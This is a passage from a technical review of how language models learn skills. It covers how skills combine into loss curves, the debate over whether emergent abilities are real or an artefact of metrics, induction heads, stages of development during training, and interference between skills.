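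| Overlap $c$ | Inputs that use skill 2 | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Gap | $T_2/T_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None also use skill 1 | 138 | 276 | 138 | 2.0 |
| 0.025 | Half also use skill 1, same direction | 111 | 237 | 126 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | All also use skill 1, same direction | 92 | 276 | 184 | 3.0 |
| −0.025 | Half also use skill 1, opposite direction | 184 | 395 | 211 | 2.1 |

With moderate positive overlap, the early boost outweighs the later slowdown, so the model learns skill 2 sooner and the gap between the transitions narrows slightly. When every use of skill 2 is also a use of skill 1, skill 2 grows twice as fast as usual while skill 1 is missing and half as fast afterwards. These effects cancel, so the model learns skill 2 no earlier than it would without overlap. The gap widens because the model still learns skill 1 much earlier.

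The ratio of the learning times is

$$\frac{T_2}{T_1}=\frac{p_1^2-c^2}{p_1p_2-c^2}$$

which is larger than $p_1/p_2$ for any overlap, positive or negative. On a logarithmic time axis, then, overlap of this kind always moves the two transitions further apart. It doesn't merge them into one gradual decline.

Overlap does make the later transition harder to see, because skill 2 grows more slowly and has less loss left to remove. Without overlap, skill 2 takes about 88 units of time to go from 10 to 90 percent, and when all its inputs are shared it takes roughly twice as long. The second step makes up 33 percent of the total fall in loss without overlap, 22 percent when half the inputs are shared and 10 percent when all of them are.

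If the two skill functions are identical, they grow together and there is only one transition, as in the redundant case.

The overshoot is an example of a more general result. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) analyses a type of two-layer network with a similar product structure, trained from vanishingly small starting weights. It proves that training jumps from one resting point to the next, and that the loss at each one is the lowest the network can reach using only the components active at that stage. With skill 1 alone, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.25. Components can also switch off again, so with a larger set of overlapping skills, the network might later drop some that it learned early.

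The two-skill calculation assumes built-in skill functions, squared error, and a correct output that is always the sum of the skills. It therefore describes overlap only among additive skills. A real network also has to learn its skills, and they may compete for the same neurons.

### What to expect from one token, a group of tokens and the whole text

If skills are all-or-nothing, two or more well-separated drops in the loss on a single token imply that at least two skills each reduced that loss when the model learned them. Michaud and colleagues describe such contributions as additive, but they only have to be partial. The NAND tasks also produce two drops, even though their reductions in loss aren't additive.

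The reverse inference is weaker. One sharp drop could mean that the token uses one skill. It could also mean that the token needs several skills and the model has just learned the last one, that any of several skills would suffice and the model has just learned the first, or that the model learned several additive skills at nearly the same time. Michaud and colleagues allow for the last possibility in whole tasks, where they expect a breakthrough if the relevant quanta are close together in the learning order.

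Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the loss on each token to extract its main drop. This fit can show when most of the improvement happened, but it can't reveal a smaller second drop because the curve has only one step.

Groups of similar tokens can separate the cases better. If all the tokens in a group use exactly the same skills in the same way, averaging their curves doesn't smooth out the steps in each one. A group is more informative if its tokens share one skill but differ in another.

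For example, suppose every token in a group uses a common skill, which the model learns at time 100, and one further skill that varies from token to token. The learning times of the further skills are spread evenly between 10 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis, so half of them come before the common skill. Together the two skills remove 4 bits from each token, and in the additive case each removes 2 bits. The average loss of the group is then:

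| Time | Additive | Both needed | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Just before 100 | 3 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Just after 100 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The group's loss jumps by 2 bits at time 100 in all three cases, but the gradual part of the curve comes entirely after the jump if the tokens need both skills, entirely before it if the skills are redundant, and on both sides if they are additive. In principle, someone could use this to tell how the skills combine without looking inside the model, but they would first have to find a group of tokens that share a skill, which is difficult in natural text.

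The aggregate loss is smooth mainly because it averages many separate predictions. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, a network learned 64 separate two-bit parities whose frequencies followed a power law. The transition in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median transition of a single task. Averaging smooths the loss however the skills combine on each token, as long as the loss on different tokens drops at different times.

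The combination rule can still change the slope of the aggregate curve. Suppose the share of skills that the model has not yet learned falls as $u=a^{-\beta}$, and that each token uses $m$ skills picked independently. The share of the removable loss that remains is

- $u$ if the skills are additive;
- $1-(1-u)^m$ if the token needs all of them, which is close to $mu$ late in training;
- $u^m=a^{-m\beta}$ if they are redundant.

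With $\beta=0.5$ and three skills per token, 10 percent of the removable loss remains at time 100 if the skills' contributions add up, 27 percent if every skill is needed, and 0.1 percent if the skills are redundant, so that any one is enough. By time 10,000, these figures fall to 1 percent, 3 percent and 0.0001 percent. Needing all three skills roughly triples the remaining loss but hardly changes the late slope of the loss curve on logarithmic axes, while redundancy makes that slope three times as steep.

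Michaud and colleagues derived their power law for predictions that each use a single quantum. By this calculation, the exponent would stay the same if tokens used several skills whose benefits add up, or needed several skills at once, but widespread redundancy would make the loss fall faster than expected from the skills' learning times alone. The skills that help with the same word are probably not independent, though. A model may tend to learn related skills at similar times, which would weaken the effect of redundancy. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for the skills in natural text, so the slope of the aggregate curve isn't enough to determine how skills combine.

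## Why tasks that require several skills at once can still jump

A test question often requires several skills, and graders usually mark an answer correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. A model's score on such a test can stay near zero for most of training and then rise quickly, while its aggregate loss falls smoothly. This can happen partly because any one test covers only a tiny share of the predictions behind the aggregate loss, and partly because of how the skills combine into a score.

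### The chance that every skill works

Suppose a task requires $k$ independent skills and each works with probability $q$. The model then completes the task with probability $q^k$. With five skills:

| Each skill works | All five work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Improving every skill from 50 to 70 percent adds 14 points to the score, and improving every skill from 70 to 90 percent adds 42.

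The formula holds only if the skills fail independently. A model with five skills that each work 90 percent of the time would complete 90 percent of the tasks if the skills always failed together, but only 50 percent if no two of them ever failed on the same task.

Multiplying the probabilities delays the rise in the score more than it steepens it. Let $u = 1-q$ be the failure rate of each skill. When $u$ is small, $q^k$ is close to $e^{-ku}$, so a task with twice as many skills reaches the same score once the failure rate is half as large. If the failure rate falls as a power law, doubling the number of skills shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. For the score on a five-skill task to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of about 18, compared with 9 for a single skill. The rise looks like a jump mainly because the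 score stays near zero for a long stretch first.

### Arora and Goyal's theory of skill combinations

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal derived a similar relationship in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* without assuming that skills fail independently. They divide text into pieces between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding each piece takes $k$ skills, which they assume are drawn at random from a long list.

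They then imagine adding multiple-choice questions that test whether the model understood each piece. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the question is who feared violence. A model that can't decide between the two groups has a loss of 1 bit. A human reader is certain of the answer, so the whole bit is excess loss, meaning loss beyond what the unpredictability of text makes unavoidable.

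The theory's central assumption is that the average loss on these questions closely tracks the model's excess loss on ordinary text. This links the model's loss to how often it makes mistakes. Arora and Goyal count a piece of text as misunderstood if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2, so if the average is 0.05, at most 10 percent of pieces can be misunderstood.

Suppose a model misunderstands 10 percent of pieces of text. If each piece used only one skill, the model could be failing completely at 10 percent of skills. But if each piece uses eight random skills, 57 percent of pieces would contain at least one of those failed skills. A model that misunderstands only 10 percent of pieces can therefore fail completely at no more than about 1.3 percent of skills.

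Their theorem extends this reasoning to partial failure. Let $\theta$ be the share of misunderstood pieces. At least a share $1-\alpha$ of skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$ whenever

$$k\theta\,D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha) > H(\theta)$$

Here $H(\theta)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, and $D$ is the relative entropy, which measures how different two coins with the given probabilities are. This formula is a shorter way of writing the condition in the paper. With eight skills per piece and $\theta = 10$ percent, at least 80 percent of skills have error rates of 31 percent or less. If $\theta$ falls to 5 percent, that limit falls to about 16 percent.

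To extend the result to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the pieces of text two by two. Each joined piece uses sixteen random skills, which they treat as eight random pairs, and has twice the average loss of a single piece. If a larger model has half the excess loss of a smaller one, its average loss on joined pieces equals the smaller model's average loss on single pieces. The theorem therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs of skills as the smaller model has on individual skills. In the scaling law they use, making the model and the dataset ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. Extending a guarantee from single skills to pairs therefore requires about a tenfold increase in both, and extending it to groups of four requires another tenfold increase.

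This is the same trade-off as in the $q^k$ calculation, where doubling the number of skills requires halving the failure rate. Neither result predicts an instantaneous jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually as models grow.

The theory also implies that models can combine skills in ways they have never seen. A list of 10,000 skills has about $10^{32}$ combinations of eight, far more than a training set of $10^{13}$ tokens could contain.

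The result depends heavily on the random mixing of skills. If a group of rare skills always occurs together, for instance in one kind of specialist text, a model could fail at all of them while misunderstanding very few pieces of text. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as finance or science, with random mixing inside each, but acknowledge that the theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within a cluster. The overall loss could therefore fall smoothly even if the model improved suddenly in one subject.

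The paper also assumes a stronger link between loss and mistakes than it proves. It shows that if the excess loss on a word is $\epsilon$, there is a two-way question about that word which the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. An excess loss of 0.02 would allow an error rate of up to 20 percent on that question. The question is artificial, since it asks which of two lists contains the next word. The paper notes that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks.

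In the theory, a mistake counts against every skill the text requires, because the theory can't identify which one failed. It can bound error rates, but it can't show whether a model learns each skill suddenly.

### Combining shape, size and colour

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested whether an image generator trained on simple shapes could produce, on request, combinations of features missing from its training images. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, large or small, red or blue, and the training images covered only some of the eight combinations.

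The hardest request was a small blue triangle, which differed in at least two properties from every combination in the training data. The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the 4th pass through the data, but still drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour, until the 10th. It could draw some new combinations in blue by around the 20th pass, but couldn't draw small blue triangles until around the 40th.

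Okawa and colleagues trained three classifiers to estimate the probabilities that an image's shape, size and colour were right, and scored the image by multiplying the three probabilities. This score rose suddenly, while an additive score for the same images rose smoothly. They regard the additive score as misleading, since it gives partial credit for a wrong answer, such as a red triangle when the request was for a blue one.

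However, much of the jump seems to come from colour alone. If shape and size are already perfect, changing the colour score from 0 to 1 raises the product from 0 to 1, while the average of the three scores rises from 0.67 to 1. The product changes three times as much as the average but over the same period, so the change is sudden only if the model learns colour suddenly.

They also give a simple formula for the general case. If a model has probability $p$ of learning each of $n$ skills at every step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all of them by step $t$ is

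$$P=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, the formula gives these times:

| Skills needed | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 10 | step 69 | step 229 |
| 5 | step 99 | step 203 | step 385 |
| 20 | step 221 | step 336 | step 522 |

The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 219 steps for one skill and 301 steps for twenty. As with $q^k$, success on the combined task starts rising later but does not rise faster. The formula describes an average over many training runs. In any single run, the model goes from failing to succeeding in one step, when it learns the last missing skill.

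A later experiment with photographs of faces partly reproduced the order in which the combinations appeared. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to large models.

### The argument that the metric creates the jump

Around 2022, researchers reported many "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the way researchers scored the tests could produce these jumps even if the models improved smoothly.

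Their main example is arithmetic. If the loss on each digit is $L$, measured with natural logarithms, the model gives the correct digit a probability of $e^{-L}$. A five-digit answer is then fully correct with a probability of about $e^{-5L}$. Suppose the loss falls by about two thirds each time the model becomes ten times larger:

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Each digit correct | Whole answer correct | Average wrong digits |
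|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 85% | 45% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero, although it already gets one digit in five right.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 models available at the time. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size, but when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was gradual. With larger test sets, even the smaller models scored above chance. The calculation treats digits as independent, which they acknowledge isn't true, but accuracy fell with answer length roughly as predicted.

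"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92 percent of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, relied on one of two metrics. One checks whether the model's output exactly matches the correct answer, and the other checks whether the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability.

The multiple-choice metric can create a jump even when the task needs only one skill. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model whose score rises smoothly with its size $s$, as $a\log s+b$, but an answer counts as a success only when that score is above a threshold $\tau$. The result on one question therefore changes from wrong to right at a single model size. If many questions had different thresholds, their results would change at different sizes, and the total score would rise gradually.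 The total would jump only if many of the questions had similar thresholds.

### What the metric cannot explain

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly. Scaling laws support this for the aggregate loss, but the loss on the tokens of a particular test may not fall smoothly. If those tokens all depend on one skill that the model learns suddenly, their loss drops suddenly too.

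A metric can give partial credit for a five-digit answer, since each digit is a separate prediction, but not for a single token that requires several skills at once, such as the answer to a parity problem. Even the loss on that token shows no partial progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out genuine emergent abilities. They called the quantization model an interesting possible explanation for them, since a larger model would be more likely to have learned every quantum a task requires.

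One of the replies, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested continuous metrics on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and a squared-error score all began to improve only after the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a metric is hard to interpret without a baseline for the task. On a four-option question, for example, a model that gives each option a 25 percent probability is only guessing.

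The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is also mixed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Pass-or-fail scoring does not easily explain that, but these measures track general properties of the models, not success at a task. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

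Baherwani and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it assigned to the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved versions, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of each 143,000-step run.

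Probability is a continuous metric, but it can still hide early progress. If the probability of the correct token rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss falls by about 10 bits, yet a graph of the probability looks flat. The loss on the same token would be a better test of whether the model learned suddenly.

Their intervention is stronger evidence because it identifies what changed. They took the attention patterns of 16 attention heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The repetition task needed two kinds of head, one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy, so a single prediction in a language model can require several components at once.

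### Differences between training runs

In the Pythia experiment, the jump came at different times in runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. In some runs of the smaller models, it never came. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) argues that this randomness can make a gradual trend look sudden.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with low scores and one with high scores. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The average score rose more gradually, mostly because the share of high-scoring runs increased.

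For example, suppose successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success is 30, 50 and 70 percent at three model sizes. The average scores are then 27, 45 and 63 percent. A researcher who trains one model of each size sees only a 0 or a 90 at each size. About half the time, the scores go from 0 to 90 percent as size increases and stay there, which looks like an ability that emerges at a particular size.

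The addition task also had a real threshold. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers in the depth experiments, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer in the width experiments. Above that threshold, the chance of success increased gradually and exceeded half only at larger sizes. Someone who trained only one model per size could therefore greatly overestimate how large a model has to be to learn the skill.

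The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any digit of the answer. That metric is continuous, but one badly predicted digit still gives the whole answer a poor score.

Their experiment on MMLU avoids this problem. Training a large model many times would have been too expensive, so they made 80 versions of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, each with its last attention layer and output layer randomly reset. They then retrained each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU data, most versions scored near zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. With 10 percent, the versions split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better.

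With 10 percent MMLU data, the loss on MMLU questions also formed separate clusters, so accuracy's pass-or-fail scoring can't be the only cause of the clustering. The pretraining loss formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds, so a model could fail to learn the answer format while its overall loss looked ordinary. These models were relearning the format after a partial reset, which may differ from learning it for the first time.

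Averaging over many skills would make the aggregate loss nearly the same in every training run, even if each skill were learned by chance. Suppose a model can learn 10,000 equally valuable skills and has an independent 50 percent chance of learning each one. The model would learn different skills in different runs, but the number learned would typically differ from the average of 5,000 by only about 50.

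Averaging over runs doesn't always produce a smooth curve. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They varied the share of other sentences in the training data that favoured the grammatical rule. When that share reached 10 percent, average accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 percent. The jump remained in the average because the chance of learning the correct rule had itself changed sharply.

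## How shared components and interference affect the averaging

Sudden gains average into a smooth curve only if they come at different times, and in Nanda and Lieberum's ten-rule task they did not. Gains could also coincide in natural text if many skills depend on a common component, because none of those skills lowers the loss until the model has learned that component. Skills without a common component can also affect each other, since training adjusts the same weights for all of them.

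### How a shared component produces a bump

Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each of which reduces the loss by 0.002 bits per token, averaged over all text. Their learning times are spread evenly between 10 and 100,000 on a logarithmic axis. The aggregate loss then falls by 0.5 bits per token with each tenfold increase in training time, and each transition is too small to see.

Now suppose 400 of these skills, spread over the same range, also need a component that the model doesn't learn until time 1,000. By then it has learned everything else that 200 of them need. When it learns the component, all 200 start working and the loss drops by 0.4 bits at once.

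| Time | Bits saved, independent skills | Bits saved, 400 skills share a component |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Just before 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Just after 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The shared component saves no extra loss in this example. It holds back some of the early gains and then releases them together.

The size of the drop follows from the formula for the aggregate loss. If skill $s$ needs the component, its progress is $\sigma_s(a)=c(a)\,r_s(a)$, where $c$ is progress on the component and $r_s$ is progress on everything else the skill needs. If $c$ jumps from 0 to 1 at point $a_c$, the loss falls by

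$$\sum_s B_s\,r_s(a_c)$$

where the sum covers the skills that need the component. If the model learns the component first, every $r_s$ is still close to zero and there is no bump. The skills then improve one at a time, as if they were independent. A bump therefore requires a component that comes late compared with the rest of what the skills need, or skills that need little besides the component. The first case may be rare, because a model has little incentive to learn the other parts of a skill while the missing component makes them useless.

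### Induction heads

Induction heads are an example of the second case. If a text mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later repeats "Anna", an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalski". It does this as part of a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find a place where "Anna" was the previous token, and copies the token it finds there. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, so a single component helps with many predictions.

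*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers throughout training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The paper also measured how much the models benefited from earlier text by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Most of this benefit appeared in the same window, and it stayed constant for the rest of training.

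The aggregate loss shows a bump at that point. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, this is the only part of training where the loss curve doesn't steadily flatten. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, have no bump.

A bump in an average over many thousands of tokens implies that the loss changed on many of them. An ability that saves 1 bit on 5 percent of tokens, for instance, would lower the average loss by 0.05 bits, which is 25 times the effect of the fact about capitals in the earlier example. Olsson and colleagues note that learning an ability such as arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to the same curve.

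When they changed the architecture so that the bump came at a different time, the timing of the induction heads and of the benefit from earlier text shifted with it. They describe the evidence that induction heads cause most of this benefit as strong for small attention-only models but correlational for large models.

Later work confirms that the heads form abruptly but gives a different picture of the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before the heads form is approximately

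$$N = 574{,}000\times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of passages per training step and $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 passages per step and about 410 million for 512. The predictions correlated closely with the observed times ($r = 0.986$) for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the size of the model made no significant difference. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore probably reflects how those particular models were trained.

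Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often word pairs repeated within the training passages. More repetition made the heads develop faster once they started forming, but didn't change when they started. When only 30 percent of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. These experiments measured how strongly a head attends to the correct earlier token, so they replicate the sudden formation of the heads but not the bump in the loss.

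The component may also be less widely shared than the 2022 paper proposed. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yin and Steinhardt that a different set of attention heads performs few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) studied a toy version of this ability and found that the model learned it in several phases, forming a new circuit in each. If an ability depends on several circuits in this way, its gains would be spread over several smaller drops in loss.

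### The syntax transition and developmental stages

Grammar is another plausible source of widely shared components. Angelica Chen and colleagues looked for one in masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), they found that the loss dropped suddenly as the models acquired syntax, and that during this transition the models developed attention patterns that follow the grammatical structure of a sentence. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) recount in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that two measures of the model's complexity spike at the same time.

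Hoogland and colleagues looked for such changes without deciding in advance which ability to test. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. If a model's loss exceeds its minimum by at most $\epsilon$ on a region of volume $V(\epsilon)$, then for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon)\approx k\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

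apart from a logarithmic factor, where $k$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For example, if the loss on a single weight $w$ is $w^2$, the permitted range of $w$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unaffected.

They estimated this coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into five stages:

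| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The two heads of the induction circuit began to pass information to each other during the second stage, before the induction behaviour was measurable. This resembles the hidden progress in sparse parity, where the weights also changed well before the loss dropped.

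Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages in runs with other random seeds, but they present the model as a case study and don't claim its stages are universal. They also expect the coefficient to detect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of induction heads. Each stage could therefore contain many smaller transitions, so finding five stages doesn't imply that the model learned only five skills.

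### The order in which models learn skills

If many skills depend on the same components, different language models might learn them in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested this with 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming the capital of a country. The other 38 are composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as translating a word into French and then writing it in capitals. The models came from four families and ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

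For each model and task, Liu, Sun and colleagues recorded the first saved version of the model that got more than 80 percent of the task's questions right. They compared the order in which models learned the tasks using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first and tasks that require knowledge, such as translation, later.

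In 54 of 76 cases (71 percent), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. Those 3 cases all involved giving the first letter of a text, which was apparently harder for the models in isolation than as part of a longer task.

The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, several times the length of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Two skills that a model learns 10 billion tokens apart can easily appear at the same checkpoint. A tie like this counts as a success, because a composite task only has to emerge "no earlier" than its components.

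The consistent order also depends on the fixed accuracy threshold. When the study instead recorded when each model reached a given share of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. The paper attributes this drop to weak models, which can reach 80 percent of a poor best score without being able to do the task. This is reasonable, but with fixed thresholds the study places every task that a model never learns at the end of the order, so two models can agree partly because they fail at the same tasks. That agreement reflects which tasks are hard and is only weak evidence about when models learn the easier ones.

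The study also offers some indirect evidence that skills improve together. It represents each task by the model's internal activity as it begins to answer, and predicts the accuracy curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. When the predictions used only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their components lack, perhaps an ability to chain operations. However, any two curves that rise at about the same time are highly correlated, so the study can't identify a shared component.

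When skills are learned in a consistent order, the aggregate curve can still be smooth or bumpy, because the averaging depends on the gaps between skills, which their order doesn't show.

### When skills wait for each other

Skills can also affect each other's timing through the training method. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two separate parity tasks, one with ten times as much weight in the training loss as the other. The lower-weighted task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would have taken if learning time were inversely proportional to weight. It began to improve rapidly only when the first task was complete. They call this the Domino effect.

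Their explanation involves optimizers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change in the weights. Plain gradient descent adds the two tasks' contributions, so each task progresses at its own rate. SignGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only for the direction. While the common task's gradient is much larger, it sets the direction for nearly every weight. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient almost disappears, and the rarer task's gradient sets the direction instead. Adam, the usual choice for language models, falls between gradient descent and SignGD.

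Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in an equation. Let $u_i$ be the part of skill $i$ that the network hasn't learned, starting at 1, and let $p_i$ be the skill's use frequency. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0}$$

where $\eta$ is the overall learning speed and $N_0$ represents effort that benefits no skill. The skills compete for a limited amount of progress, and each receives a share in proportion to $p_iu_i$. For two skills, the equation implies that $u_2=u_1^{\,p_2/p_1}$. If the first skill is nine times as common as the second, the network has learned 23 percent of the second by the time it has learned 90 percent of the first. If it is a hundred times as common, the figure is only 2 percent.

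The Domino model is the extreme case in which every skill is far more common than the next and no effort is wasted. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes equally long. If the loss due to each skill falls linearly, the aggregate loss is a series of straight segments. Each segment is less steep than the one before because the next skill is rarer, so the decline never speeds up and the curve has no bump, even though no two transitions overlap in time.

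This changes the exponent of the scaling curve. The quantization model assumes use frequencies of $p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, while Liu and colleagues write $p_k\propto k^{-\alpha}$, so their $\alpha$ is larger by 1. Converted to the notation of the quantization model, the predictions are:

| | Independent quanta | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the $n$-th skill | $\propto n^{\alpha+1}$ | $\propto n$ |
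| Loss exponent for training steps | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | $\alpha$ |
| Loss exponent for model size | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |

Both models imply that the loss remaining after $n$ skills are learned is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. They differ only in how long those skills take to learn. With $\alpha=0.5$ (1.5 in Liu and colleagues' notation), halving the remaining loss takes 8 times as many steps if the quanta are independent and 4 times as many in the Domino model.

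Power-law frequencies are in tension with the model's assumptions. At $\alpha=0.5$, the 101st skill is only 1.5 percent rarer than the 100th, so the network would learn them almost together. The exponent can stay the same even when the skills' transitions overlap. If $N_0=0$, summing the equation over all skills shows that total progress increases at the constant rate $\eta$, regardless of how it is divided among them, so the number of skills learned is still roughly proportional to time.

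Measurements don't clearly favour either model. Liu and colleagues compare the models' predictions with fits to the data behind Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained to study scaling. The original fit gave an exponent of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. From that model-size exponent, independent quanta would predict a data exponent of 0.25, and the Domino model would predict 0.34. The original fit is closer to independent quanta, but a later analysis of the same data gave a data exponent of 0.37, which is closer to the Domino model. In networks trained on 500 parity tasks, the exponents for the best-performing versions of Adam tended to lie between the two predictions.

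The two models are almost impossible to tell apart when exponents are as small as the one Michaud and colleagues measured in Pythia. With $\alpha=0.083$, they predict exponents of 0.077 and 0.083 for training steps.

### When gains on some tokens cause losses on others

Besides delaying or accelerating one another, skills can make each other worse. Liu and colleagues represent each skill as a direction of change in the network's weights. When there are more skills than weights, these directions can't all be perpendicular, so improving one skill also improves or worsens others. In simulations with up to 100 skills and 10 weights, the network never learned some skills, and its performance on some fell below random guessing. Other skills improved for a while and then declined.

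A simpler skill can also interfere with learning a better one that does the same job. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on random sequences in which the current token determines the probabilities for the next. The models first gave every token the same probability, then relied on how often each token had occurred in the sequence, and finally switched rapidly to counting pairs of tokens. The paper reports evidence that models learn the best solution later when simpler ones are available.

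In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that gains and losses increasingly cancel out in language models. They trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and examined two larger ones, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve consists of two nearly straight lines. Improvement slows abruptly where the lines meet, between steps 3,700 and 6,000 depending on the model.

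There are two ways for the aggregate loss to slow down. The loss on individual tokens could change by smaller amounts, or increases on some tokens could offset decreases on others. To separate them, Mircea and colleagues write $\Delta\ell_i$ for the change in loss on token $i$ between two points in training and define

$$M=\text{average of }|\Delta\ell_i|,\qquad D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|}$$

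The size of the change in aggregate loss is then $M(1-D)$. The value of $D$ is 0 if every token improves and 1 if increases and decreases cancel completely.

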